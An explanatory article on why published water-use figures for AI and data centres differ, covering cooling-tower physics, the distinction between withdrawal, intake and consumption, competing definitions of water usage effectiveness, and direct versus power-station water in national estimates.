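# How resource-use metrics for AI can mislead: the case of water

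## Why computing uses water, and what a water figure is made of

Data centres house the computers that run websites, cloud storage and artificial intelligence (AI). The computers give off heat, which many data centres remove by evaporating water. As companies have built more data centres for AI, the amount of water they use has become publicly disputed, partly because the published figures differ so widely.

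Two figures from the summer of 2025 for the water used by AI assistants differ by a factor of about 170. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, calculated that the median text prompt to Google's assistant, Gemini, consumes 0.26 millilitres of water (0.00007 US gallons), or about five drops. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) puts a 400-token response from its assistant, Le Chat, at 45 millilitres (0.012 gallons), or three tablespoons. A token is a word or a piece of one, and 400 of them make roughly a page of text.

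Both figures can be correct. Google counted only the water that its data centres take in and do not return. Mistral counted water used over the life cycle of the service, including manufacturing the servers and generating their electricity. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, compares the two figures and attributes such gaps to differences in scope and method. But the companies also run different models on different machines, so nobody can tell from the two numbers alone how much of the gap comes from the accounting and how much from the technology.

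### Where the heat goes

All the electrical energy that flows into an AI chip eventually turns into heat, according to *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas*, a white paper from COMPASS, a research consortium at the University of Texas at Austin. The data center has to remove that heat as fast as the electricity arrives. A rack, the cabinet that holds a stack of servers, drew 4 to 5 kilowatts in 2010, while racks of recent AI chips can draw more than 80 to 100 kilowatts.

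Heat leaves a large data centre in three stages. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes them as loops because in each one a fluid circulates, picking up heat at one end and releasing it at the other.

The server loop carries heat away from the chips. Fans blow air through the racks, or, in the densest AI racks, pumps push liquid through metal plates that sit directly on the chips. The building loop takes over at a heat exchanger, where heat passes from one fluid to another without the two mixing. Its fluid is usually chilled water. A chiller, which is a refrigerator on an industrial scale, keeps that water cold and pushes the heat on, together with the heat of its own compressor. The outdoor loop then brings everything to a device on the roof or beside the building that releases it, nearly always into the air. Some newer designs do without the middle stage: if the chips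 tolerate warm liquid, the outdoor equipment can cool it well enough with no chiller running. (Names vary between documents. COMPASS calls the server loop "secondary" and everything after it "primary".)

Some data centres also mist water into the air that cools the servers, and most use a little to control humidity and to supply staff kitchens and toilets. But large-scale evaporation usually happens in the outdoor loop, and the choice of device there has the most effect on water use.

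### Cooling towers and dry coolers

Cooling towers use evaporative cooling. Warm water enters at the top and falls as a spray while a fan draws outdoor air up through it. Part of the water evaporates and carries away heat, and the rest collects at the bottom, cooler, and recirculates. A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outdoor air over sealed pipes, and the air absorbs heat without any water evaporating.

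A cooling tower can use evaporation to bring water below the temperature of the surrounding air, but a dry cooler can never get its fluid colder than the air that blows over it, and Masanet's rule of thumb allows a gap of 5 °C. If the servers can be cooled with liquid at 45 °C, a dry cooler is enough until the outdoor air reaches 40 °C. If they need liquid at 25 °C, it is enough only until the air reaches 20 °C, and above that a chiller has to do the rest of the cooling, which uses more electricity. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated liquid-cooled data centres in 57 cities. They found that the data centres could do without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year in every climate zone if the servers could be cooled with liquid at 33 °C when using evaporative cooling, or at 49 °C when using dry cooling.

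How much water a tower needs follows from physics. Turning liquid water into vapour takes a definite amount of energy, the latent heat, which Zhang and colleagues approximate as 2,501 − 2.361*T* kilojoules per kilogram, where *T* is the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 25 °C that comes to 2,442 kilojoules. A kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kilojoules, so the water needed to carry off one kilowatt-hour of heat is

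3,600 ÷ 2,442 = 1.47 kilograms.

Removing a kilowatt-hour of heat entirely by evaporation takes about 1.5 litres (0.4 gallons) of water. This amount barely changes with temperature, from 1.46 litres at 15 °C to 1.49 litres at 35 °C.

Real towers can use less or more water than this. They use less when some of the heat leaves by warming the air instead of evaporating water, which happens more in cool climates. They use more because evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators have to drain some of the concentrated water and replace it. At the concentration Zhang and colleagues assume, this adds an eighth to the evaporated amount. A running chiller also adds heat that the tower must remove. Across all the climates and coolant temperatures they simulated, a tower needed between 0.38 and 2.63 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour of electricity the computers used.

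Figures from operating companies fall inside that range. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites direct water use (water used at the data centre itself) of 1.55 litres per kilowatt-hour for evaporative cooling, and 1.13 for a large technology company with both evaporative and other sites in the United States. The first figure is very close to the textbook 1.47, though this may be partly luck if the savings and the extras roughly cancel.

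### What "closed loop" means

Technology companies now often answer worries about water with the phrase "closed loop". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the company's new AI data centres, which use closed-loop cooling, need as little water in a year as a restaurant (Uko, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says new AI data centers use as little water annually*). Critics replied that this does nothing about the more than 500 data centres Microsoft already has.

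A closed loop is a circuit in which the same fluid keeps circulating. If a data centre has a building loop, that loop is closed, and so is the server loop in any data centre that cools its chips with liquid. Both loops are still closed when a cooling tower on the roof evaporates water all day. Even a closed outdoor loop may evaporate water. In a closed-circuit cooling tower, the fluid stays inside a coil, but a pump sprays other water over the coil, and that water evaporates. Some "dry" coolers also have a spray for hot days. Microsoft's claim is quite believable if dry coolers release the heat, but a system can be called "closed loop" without using them.

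A closed loop also needs filling. None of the 31 studies of data-centre water that Masanet reviewed had counted this water, so he estimated it for a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment. He started from a builders' rule that a chilled-water circuit holds 3 to 10 gallons (11 to 38 litres) per ton of cooling capacity (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts). After allowing for a safety margin and electrical losses, he estimated that the first fill takes 0.47 to 1.5 million litres (124,000 to 396,000 gallons) of intake (water that enters the site). That is as much as 3 to 8 average American homes use indoors in a year. Multiplying his stated inputs gives a slightly lower range, about 0.43 to 1.4 million litres, but the difference has no practical importance.

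The fill is very little water for a site of this size. By the calculation above, removing 100 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporation uses about 147,000 litres (39,000 gallons) an hour, so the fill equals between three and ten hours of evaporation. Operators also flush and refill the circuits from time to time. A data centre with closed loops and dry coolers therefore uses some water, but very little compared with the amounts that have caused the dispute.

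A data centre also uses water indirectly through its electricity, because most power stations use water. Coal, nuclear and many gas-fired plants drive turbines with steam, which they then have to cool, often with river water or cooling towers. Wind turbines and solar panels need almost no water. *There are many ways to minimise water use related to AI operations*, an article on the OECD's AI website, puts this indirect use at 80% or more of a data centre's total in many regions.

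### Drops, gallons and acre-feet

United Nations University's *AI’s Environmental Cost, Made Visible* lists Google's figure as five drops, OpenAI's figure for a ChatGPT query as a fifteenth of a teaspoon and Mistral's as 0.05 litres. In millilitres, these are roughly 0.26, 0.3 and 50, the last rounded up from 45.

A US gallon is 3.785 litres, and an imperial gallon is a fifth larger. A cubic metre, common in company reports, is 1,000 litres or 264 US gallons. American water managers often count in acre-feet. An acre-foot is the volume that covers an acre one foot deep, about 1.23 million litres or 326,000 US gallons.

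The units of ratios need the same care. COMPASS gives the direct water use of cooling towers as 0.46 to 0.66 gallons per kilowatt-hour, or 1.7 to 2.5 litres. A reader who missed the unit would think this was less than the 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour worked out above, when it is more.

### The parts of a resource figure

The Google and Mistral figures are hard to compare even in a common unit. To interpret either one, a reader needs to know what it counts, where its boundary lies, what it is divided by, which place and period it covers, and whether it was metered or modelled.

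| | Google, 0.26 mL | Mistral, 45 mL |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Consumption: fresh water taken in minus water returned | Consumption, by a standard life-cycle indicator |
| Boundary | The data centre only | Life cycle, including server manufacture; users' devices left out |
| Divisor | The median Gemini text prompt | One 400-token response |
| Place and period | Energy for May 2025; water at the previous year's average for Google's AI data centres | No sites named; published July 2025 |
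| Metered or modelled | Electricity metered, water calculated from it | Modelled; Mistral calls it "a first approximation" |

Each of these can mislead, beginning with the quantity counted. Google says that it consumes 80% of the water it withdraws, so the same prompt would come to about 0.33 millilitres if measured by the water the data centre withdraws. Researchers also define "consumption" differently. Zhang and colleagues include the mineral-laden water drained from a cooling tower, whereas under Masanet's definitions that water is discharge.

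Moving the boundary usually has a much larger effect. According to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), American data centres consume 17 to 19 billion gallons (64 to 72 billion litres) of water a year directly, while one analysis found that generating their electricity consumed 211 billion gallons (799 billion litres) in 2023. Two people could therefore cite respectable sources for the same data centres and give figures that differ more than tenfold.

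Water use per answer, or per any other unit, is easier to picture than a total, but it can also be misread. If a company halves the water used per answer and its assistant gives four times as many answers, its total water use doubles while the published figure improves. Elsworth and colleagues chose to report a median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. That makes the median a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts will probably underestimate the total.

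Averaging across sites also hides large differences between them. Google's calculation applies a single rate of 1.15 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour across its AI data centres, but the company has promised to use air cooling in normal operation at its new sites in areas of high water stress. A prompt processed at one of those sites will consume almost no water on site, while one processed at a data centre with cooling towers in a hot, dry place may well consume more than the average.

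Google measured the electricity its machines used for a prompt and multiplied it by that rate, rather than metering the water directly. Leaving out the building's overhead, 0.22 watt-hours gives 0.25 millilitres, and rounding can explain the remaining 0.01. Models that start from less direct data depend heavily on assumptions few readers will notice. Zhang and colleagues first assumed that a cooling tower's spray runs whenever the outdoor air is above freezing, and got a median of 1.21 litres per kilowatt-hour. When they raised that threshold to 20 °C, with the same buildings and weather, the median fell to 0.37.

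Energy and carbon figures have the same parts and go wrong in the same ways. The median Gemini prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours if one counts the whole machine, the idle spares and the building's overhead, but 0.10 if one counts only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. The usual measure of a data centre's energy efficiency, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is its total electricity use divided by the computers' share. Warmer coolant saves cooling energy but makes the chips draw more power, both of which lower the PUE. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of an evaporatively cooled site in San Francisco, total electricity use was lowest with coolant at 21 °C. Above that temperature, the PUE kept improving while the site used more electricity.

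A carbon figure depends heavily on how the electricity's emissions are counted. In 2024, Google's electricity produced 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by location-based accounting, which uses the local grid's emissions, and 94 grams by market-based accounting, which credits the company for the clean power it has contracted for. The published carbon figure for a Gemini prompt uses the market-based rate, which puts electricity's share at 0.023 grams. The location-based rate would raise that share to 0.083 grams.

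## Withdrawal, intake, consumption and discharge

The Google and Mistral figures both count consumption. Many other published figures give only water "use", which can mean any of four quantities. Masanet distinguishes them by where the water comes from and where it goes:

- **Withdrawal** is water taken from a river, lake or aquifer, whether or not it later goes back.
- **Intake** is water entering the facility, from a utility's pipe or directly from nature. Masanet's own word is "input".
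- **Discharge** is water the facility sends out again, to a sewer, a treatment works or a water body.
- **Consumption** is intake minus discharge. At a data centre, this is mostly water that has evaporated.

Withdrawal and intake are equal if a data centre pumps from its own well, but withdrawal is larger if it buys water from a city, because city pipes leak. If a tenth of the water escapes on the way, the city has to withdraw about 4.4 million litres from the river for 4 million litres (1.06 million gallons) to reach the data centre's meter.

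Few published figures include the leaks, and writing about data centres often uses "withdrawal" to mean intake. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief from the Pacific Institute, a water research organisation, compiles the "withdrawals" of 65 large data centres. The main suppliers were municipal systems and 76% of the water was of drinking quality, so most of these figures are intake in Masanet's terms.

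### The water balance of a cooling tower

A cooling tower shows how intake, consumption and discharge are related. The operator drains mineral-laden water, called "blowdown", from the tower. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *WaterSense at Work* (2012), the fresh water added equals evaporation plus blowdown, plus small losses from leaks and drifting droplets. Those losses are negligible in a well-run modern tower.

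Engineers describe the build-up of minerals by the "cycles of concentration", *C*, which is how many times saltier the drained water is than the fresh water. All the minerals that enter with the intake have to leave with the discharge, so *C* also equals intake divided by discharge. If *E* is the evaporation, then

intake = *E* + discharge, and discharge = intake ÷ *C*,

which gives

intake = *E* × *C* ÷ (*C* − 1).

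At four cycles of concentration, a tower that evaporates 3 million litres (793,000 gallons) takes in 4 million litres and discharges 1 million, so it consumes 75% of its intake. The table gives results for the same evaporation at other numbers of cycles.

| Cycles of concentration | Intake (million litres) | Discharge (million litres) | Consumption (million litres) | Share of intake consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
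| 2 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 67% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 6 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 83% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 90% |

EPA recommends raising a cooling tower's cycles of concentration from three to six to save water, which cuts intake by a fifth. The utility supplies less water, but consumption stays the same because removing the same heat evaporates the same amount. The share of intake consumed rises, so a site that reports only this share will look worse after the improvement.

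According to the EPA, many cooling towers run at two to four cycles, though six or more may be possible. *Making AI Less 'Thirsty'*, by Li, Yang and colleagues, gives a range of three to ten for data centres, depending on water quality. Google's figure of 80% consumed would correspond to five cycles if all its water went through cooling towers.

The Pacific Institute's data fit this arithmetic quite well. Of the 65 data centres, 36 had figures for both intake and consumption, and the median site consumed 74% of its intake, as a tower would at just under four cycles. But the sites ranged from 10% to 94%, and the mean was 59%. Cooley and Shimabuku suspect that the low values come from sites with air or once-through cooling, but the companies did not report their cooling systems consistently enough to check.

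Even 59% is high for a customer of a city water system. Across the contiguous United States, people and businesses consume only about 12% of the public water supply, because most of the water goes down a drain.

*A Dataset for Research on Water Sustainability* (2024) counts only evaporated water as a cooling tower's consumption. Zhang and colleagues also count blowdown, which raises the figure by a third at four cycles of concentration.

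### Once-through cooling at power stations

Confusing intake with consumption usually changes the water figure for a data centre with cooling towers by about a third, while confusing withdrawal with consumption can change the figure for a power station by a factor of 50 or more.

The reason is once-through cooling. A power station that uses it pumps water from a river, lake or sea past its condensers, where the water absorbs heat, and then returns nearly all of it, warmer. Warming water removes far less heat per litre than evaporating it does. Raising a kilogram of water by 10 °C takes only about 42 kilojoules. To remove one kilowatt-hour of heat, a station that warms its cooling water by 10 °C needs

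3,600 ÷ 42 = 86 litres (23 gallons),

compared with about 1.5 litres if all the heat goes into evaporation. A nuclear plant turns roughly a third of its heat into electricity, so it has to get rid of about two kilowatt-hours of heat for each one it generates. With once-through cooling, that means withdrawing about 170 litres (45 gallons) per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

Published estimates agree with this rough calculation. In the ranges Masanet reproduces, withdrawal runs from zero to more than 200 litres (53 gallons) per kilowatt-hour, depending on the type of plant and its cooling. Consumption is below 5 litres (1.3 gallons) per kilowatt-hour for every type of thermal plant.

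Withdrawal and consumption can rank the same technologies in opposite orders. If the nuclear plant had cooling towers running at four cycles, it would withdraw about 4 litres per kilowatt-hour and consume about 3. It would withdraw over 97% less than with once-through cooling but probably consume more, because a warmed river loses only part of its extra heat by evaporation. Someone who wants to protect fish might therefore prefer the towers, unless they are more worried about how much water is left downstream.

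For the American grid as a whole, Li and colleagues cite averages of 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour (11.6 and 0.8 gallons), a ratio of 14. (The withdrawal figure excludes water that passes through hydropower turbines, which would be far larger than the rest.) They projected that in 2027 AI worldwide, directly and through its electricity, would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water (1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons) and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion (100 to 159 billion gallons). They compare the first range with half of the United Kingdom's annual withdrawal. The comparison is fair because both figures measure withdrawal, but a reader could wrongly infer that all this water is consumed, when about nine-tenths of it would be discharged.

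A few data centres also use once-through cooling, including some cooled by seawater and some that float or sit underwater. They withdraw a lot of water and consume almost none, so the choice between the two terms matters as much for them as for a power station.

### What each quantity is good for

Consumption is the best guide to how much water remains for other users in the river basin. Unlike withdrawals, it can also be added up along a river without counting the same water twice. If three power stations in a row each withdraw the same litre and return it, their withdrawals total three litres, although the river has lost almost no water.

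Intake matters to the utility because its pipes, pumps and treatment works have to be large enough for every litre a customer takes, whether that litre then evaporates or goes into a sewer. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, which studies the effect of data centres on public water systems, therefore counts the centres' intake rather than their consumption.

Withdrawal measures how much a user depends on a water source and competes with others for it. A once-through power station consumes little water, but it may have to cut its output in a drought if the river gets too low or too warm. Its pumps also draw in fish eggs and larvae, and the more water it withdraws, the more of them it tends to kill.

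Discharge adds to the load on the sewage works or river that receives it. In the worked example, 1 million litres of discharge carries all the minerals that arrived in 4 million litres of intake, plus the chemicals the operator added to control scale, corrosion and microbes. Running the tower at more cycles makes the discharge smaller but saltier. Of the 31 studies Masanet reviewed, one estimated how much water data centres discharge, and none measured what was in it.

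Measuring these quantities is cheap. In 2012 EPA said that fitting meters to the intake and discharge lines would cost under $1,000 for most towers. It also said that metering can save money, because some utilities will waive the sewer charge on water that a customer can prove has evaporated.

### Whether returned water counts

Figures for consumption alone leave out the effects of returned water, which can come back hot, dirty or in a different place. One argument for reporting only consumption is that others can still use the returned water, so they lose nothing. This is nearly true of the quantity of water in a large river.

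Grubert, Rogers and Sanders (2020), in *Consistent Terminology and Reporting Are Needed to Describe Water Quantity Use*, calculated how much water would be needed to dilute the heat from American power stations, assuming that the stations return their cooling water 10 °C warmer and that rivers can tolerate a rise of 3 °C. Adding this volume to the energy system's consumption would raise the total by about 4,000%. They do not recommend doing so, because the added volume measures pollution and nobody has removed that water. They would keep quantity and quality in separate figures. That seems right, but it means that low consumption does not show that the returned water is harmless.

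Contaminated discharge from a data centre is a smaller problem than heated discharge from a power station, but the contamination can last longer. A river gradually loses the extra heat to the air, but dissolved salts stay in the water, and ordinary sewage treatment does not remove them.

Definitions of "consumption" differ on whether it includes water returned to a different source. Suppose a city pumps groundwater, sells it to a data centre, treats the discharge and releases it into a river, so that none returns to the aquifer. Under ISO 14046, the international standard for water footprints, water released into a different drainage basin or the sea counts as consumed. Grubert and colleagues interpret this as covering a move from an aquifer to a river. Under that interpretation, the tower in the worked example consumes all 4 million litres of its intake, compared with 3 million under Masanet's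 definition.

The US Geological Survey, which compiles the country's water statistics, changed its definition of water consumption in 2013. Until April, its glossary included water "otherwise removed from the immediate water environment". By mid-May, it stated that water returned to a different watershed was not consumed. Grubert and colleagues found the change by comparing archived copies of the web page, but they could not tell whether the agency had changed how it counted or only how it described its existing practice.

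To see how much such choices matter, they recalculated their earlier estimate of the water consumed by the American energy system, using the same data but other definitions. Leaving out salty water lowered the total by 19%. Not counting transfers between basins as consumption lowered it by 17%, as did subtracting the water that forms when fuel burns. Together, these changes lowered the total by about half. Including the rain and soil moisture that energy crops take up raised it by 270%.

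Their remedy is to define every term by where the water physically starts and ends. They would count water moved out of its basin as consumed and replace the word "use" with a more specific term almost everywhere. They also distinguish discharge, which is any liquid water released, from "return flow", which is only the water that goes back to its original source.

A data-centre operator could fairly object that it does not decide where the city releases treated sewage, and may not know. Grubert and colleagues would have the operator write "unknown" in that case. Their proposal does not require anyone to accept the wider definition of consumption. If an operator reports its intake and its source, and its discharge and its destination, a reader can calculate consumption under either definition, which is impossible from a single consumption figure.

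The meaning of "use" has been even less stable. In the U.S. Geological Survey's five-yearly reports, "water use" meant withdrawals in 1950. The agency widened the term to include consumption in the report for 1960, and return flow and uses within the river channel from 1978. In the report for 1985, it redefined the term as withdrawals plus deliveries. Only 35% of the data-centre studies Masanet reviewed gave explicit, unambiguous definitions, and vague terms such as "footprint", "demand" and "usage" outnumbered "withdrawal" and "consumption" by nearly 1.5 to 1.

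### Water usage effectiveness

The data-centre industry's standard measure of water efficiency, water usage effectiveness (WUE), has one of these vague terms in its name. WUE is litres of water per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by the computing equipment, so a lower value is better. Patterson, Azevedo and colleagues proposed it for the Green Grid, an industry consortium, in *Water Usage Effectiveness (WUE)* (2011), as a companion to PUE.

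The formula for water usage effectiveness (WUE) divides "annual site water usage" by the electricity the computers use. The paper that sets out the formula includes blowdown as well as evaporation, so Masanet concludes that "usage" means intake. Many people have read it differently, including Li and colleagues and Cooley and Shimabuku, who define WUE by consumption.

The international standard *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 9* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines WUE as consumption divided by the computers' energy, and calculates annual water usage as the water entering the data centre minus the water returned. But it also sets out three categories of measurement, and as Masanet explains, each uses a different numerator, so the standard does not settle which water WUE should count. Category 1 is intake, with nothing subtracted. Category 2 subtracts only water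 that leaves for non-industrial reuse, such as irrigating a park. Category 3 adds the water used to generate the site's electricity, and subtracts rainwater and all water that others reuse.

The cooling tower from the worked example can have any of these values. Suppose it evaporates 3 million litres while the computers use 2 million kilowatt-hours and the whole site uses 2.4 million, which gives a PUE of 1.2. The discharge goes to a sewer, nobody reuses it, the site collects no rainwater, and the grid consumes the American average of 3.1 litres of water per kilowatt-hour.

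| Version of WUE | Water counted | Million litres | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Grid, 2011 | Intake | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| ISO/IEC, general formula | Intake minus discharge | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| ISO/IEC, Category 1 | Intake | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| ISO/IEC, Category 2 | Intake minus non-industrial reuse | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| ISO/IEC, Category 3 | Intake plus water for electricity, minus rainwater and reuse | 11.4 | 5.7 |

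If the city used all the discharge to irrigate a park, the Category 2 value would fall to 1.5, with no change at the data centre. The Category 3 value is even less certain. ISO/IEC define the factor for electricity as the "amount of water that is used to produce energy", and "used" could again mean either withdrawn or consumed. Using the average American withdrawal of 43.8 litres per kilowatt-hour would give a Category 3 value of about 55 instead of 5.7.

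Confusing intake with consumption could change whether a site is judged to meet a limit. EUDCA's *Water Usage Effectiveness (WUE)*, a white paper from the European Data Centre Association, gives the formula for Category 1, which measures intake, but labels the numerator "water consumption". It then describes the Category 1 limit that an industry agreement, the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, sets for new data centres. The limit is 0.4 litres (0.1 gallons) per kilowatt-hour for a site that uses drinking water in a cool region with high water stress, and it is looser elsewhere. A site there that evaporates 0.35 litres per kilowatt-hour in towers running at four cycles would take in 0.47 litres. It would fail the limit as the pact defines it, but an operator who took the white paper's label literally would report a pass.

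Published values rarely come with enough information to tell which category of water use they measure. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a review funded by Amazon Web Services, found that some large operators calculate WUE from withdrawal, some calculate it from consumption, and others do not say which they use. None of the 31 studies in Masanet's review stated the category of the WUE values it used.

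According to the standard, WUE does not account for changes in water quality. Even when the measure is clearly labelled, a litre of returned salty blowdown therefore cancels a litre of drinking water in the general formula. A revision of the standard began in April 2024, according to *Information technology*, a project record from DIN, the German standards body.

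## Water at the data centre and water at the power station

In the worked example, adding the water used to generate the site's electricity nearly tripled its WUE. Most researchers keep that water separate and divide a data centre's water use into three parts:

- **Direct water use** is water used at the data centre itself, mainly for cooling.
- **Indirect water use** is water used to generate the electricity that the data centre buys or makes. Some researchers also include water used to extract fuel and to manufacture turbines and solar panels.
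- **Embodied water** is water used to make the chips, equipment and buildings.

Some authors call these Scopes 1, 2 and 3. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) adapts the names from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard companies use to report carbon emissions.

### The equation

Masanet gives the usual method for estimating the first two parts. If the computers use *E* kilowatt-hours and each kilowatt-hour from the grid takes *I* litres of water to generate, then

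total water = *E* × WUE + *E* × PUE × *I*.

The first term is direct water use and the second is indirect. PUE appears only in the second because the power stations supply the whole site, including its cooling equipment, while WUE is already expressed per kilowatt-hour of computing. WUE and *I* must also both measure consumption or both measure withdrawal, because adding direct consumption to indirect withdrawal gives a total with no clear meaning.

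A site with a PUE of 1.2 uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity for every kilowatt-hour its computers use. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate an American average of 1.45 for 2024, but only 1.145 for sites that serve AI equipment. The value depends partly on where the operator measures the computers' electricity. If the operator measures it where power leaves the backup batteries, losses in the wiring and transformers beyond them count as computing, which lowers the PUE. Masanet warns that using such a PUE in the equation underestimates indirect water use.

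The factor *I* is the water intensity of electricity, and it varies far more than PUE. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) gives consumption per kilowatt-hour as 0.01 litres for wind, 0.03 for solar, 1.17 for natural gas and 2.20 for coal (0.003, 0.008, 0.31 and 0.58 gallons). The figure for hydropower can be much higher, depending on how much of a reservoir's evaporation one attributes to electricity. Even for the United States as a whole, the studies Masanet reviewed used averages from 1.11 to 7.6 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour. Some of the data are also old. He traced the value behind one projection for 2030 to measurements from 1995 to 2000.

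The computers in the worked example used 2 million kilowatt-hours, at a WUE of 1.5 (by consumption) and a PUE of 1.2. Suppose it could connect to either of two grids, one running entirely on coal and the other half on gas and half on wind, with an average intensity of 0.59. On the coal grid, its total consumption in million litres is

2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.2 × 2.20 = 3.0 + 5.3 = 8.3 (2.2 million gallons).

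On the other grid it is

2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.2 × 0.59 = 3.0 + 1.4 = 4.4 (1.2 million gallons).

The table adds a version of the site with dry coolers and an assumed PUE of 1.4.

| Cooling | Grid | Direct consumption (million litres) | Indirect consumption (million litres) | Total (million litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers | Coal | 3.0 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Towers | Half gas, half wind | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
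| Dry coolers | Coal | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Dry coolers | Half gas, half wind | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

For the same data centre with cooling towers, indirect consumption is nearly two-thirds of total water consumption on the coal grid and a third on the other grid. Dry coolers save 3 million litres on site, but they use more electricity, and generating it consumes water. The net saving is 2.1 million litres on the coal grid and 2.8 million on the other.

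### The Berkeley estimate

The best-known national figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025). It estimates that data centres directly consumed 66 billion litres (17.4 billion gallons) of water in 2023. Its estimate of indirect consumption that year, mentioned earlier, is about 12 times as large, at nearly 800 billion litres (211 billion gallons).

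The laboratory modelled both numbers. It first estimated how many servers and other machines were running, mainly from records of equipment shipments, and how much power they drew. It then simulated the common cooling systems using weather data from 965 stations, which gave a range of PUE and WUE values for each type of data centre. It combined these with assumptions about where the data centres were and how they were cooled to estimate electricity use, at 176 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), and direct consumption.

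To estimate indirect water consumption, the laboratory assigned each county to its balancing authority, the body that matches supply and demand on one part of the grid. It calculated each authority's water intensity from the water consumption of individual power plants and the electricity that neighbouring authorities exchanged. The average for data centres was 4.52 litres (1.2 gallons) per kilowatt-hour, slightly above the 4.35 litres for all American electricity. Multiplying the data-centre average by their electricity use of 176 billion kilowatt-hours gives an indirect consumption of 796 billion litres.

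The direct figure may be too low because the simulations assume that cooling systems run as designed, which the laboratory says they rarely do. One design common among the largest operators cools with outdoor air and evaporates water only in hot weather. The model gives almost no water use for this design, while some operators report 0.1 to 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour for similar systems.

The laboratory's average WUE of just over 0.36 litres per kilowatt-hour is also hard to reconcile with the figure of 66 billion litres. WUE should be multiplied by computing electricity alone, which was about 126 terawatt-hours at a PUE of 1.4, and that gives only 45 billion litres. Multiplying by the full 176 terawatt-hours gives a result close to 66 billion. Masanet found that more than a third of the studies of direct water use likewise divide water by a site's total electricity, so a reader who takes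 their values for true WUEs will underestimate the water.

For lack of data on individual sites, the indirect figure leaves out the electricity that data centres generate themselves and their contracts to buy power from particular wind farms, solar farms or other plants. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble*, by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that including both could lower the figure, since the largest companies say they match all their electricity with renewable power. Its other main criticism is that the laboratory included evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. Without hydropower, ITIF puts average water consumption for plants that run on heat at 0.47 gallons (1.8 litres) per kilowatt-hour.

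If all 176 terawatt-hours had that intensity, indirect consumption would be about 313 billion litres (83 billion gallons), less than half the laboratory's indirect figure but almost five times its direct figure. Indirect consumption would equal direct consumption only if the intensity fell to 0.38 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is below even ITIF's figure of 0.49 for solar-heavy California. The factor of 12 is therefore quite uncertain, but indirect consumption very probably exceeded direct consumption in the country as a whole.

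Both figures cover all data centres, not just AI. Specialised AI servers used a little over 40 of the nearly 100 terawatt-hours that servers consumed in 2023. Readers can also lose track of where the water was used. A caption in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Center for Water Policy talks about the extreme amounts of water used* says the combined 228 billion gallons (863 billion litres) was consumed "at data centers", but also attributes 92.5% of it to indirect use.

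In June 2026 the laboratory published an update by Smith and colleagues that revises the estimates of electricity use but not of water use. They estimate that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, 14% more than their revised figure for 2023. At the old intensity of 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour, indirect water consumption in 2024 would be about 868 billion litres (229 billion gallons), but the grid's water intensity may have changed since then.

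### Should a data centre answer for the power station's water?

The argument for counting indirect water is that power stations would generate less electricity, and so evaporate less water, without the data centre. Leaving it out also makes some cooling choices look better than they are, because an operator can cut its direct water use by using more electricity.

*Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) calculates the size of this effect for a hypothetical site in Michigan with 200 megawatts of computing equipment. Replacing chillers that use cooling towers with air-cooled ones reduced direct consumption by 97%, from 6.45 to 0.21 billion litres a year (1.7 billion to 55 million gallons). But the site used 32% more electricity, so its indirect consumption also rose by 32%. Total consumption fell by 44%, from 10.93 to 6.12 billion litres,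 but a company that published only its direct consumption could truthfully report a 97% cut.

Air cooling still saved a lot of water. Based on these results, it saves water overall as long as generating each extra kilowatt-hour consumes less than 6.4 litres, which is true of every kind of thermal plant in the ranges Masanet reproduces. The extra electricity use is probably exaggerated too, since Alston and colleagues gave both designs the least efficient values in Berkeley's ranges for midsize data centres. Their results imply PUEs of about 1.8 and 2.3, far above what Smith and colleagues estimate for AI sites.

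A data centre's operator affects how much water power stations consume, because it decides how much electricity to use and which grid to connect to. One objection to counting this indirect water is that the operator does not control the power station, and a utility may have chosen the station's cooling system decades before anyone planned the data centre. But companies already report the carbon emissions from the electricity they buy, even though they do not run the plants.

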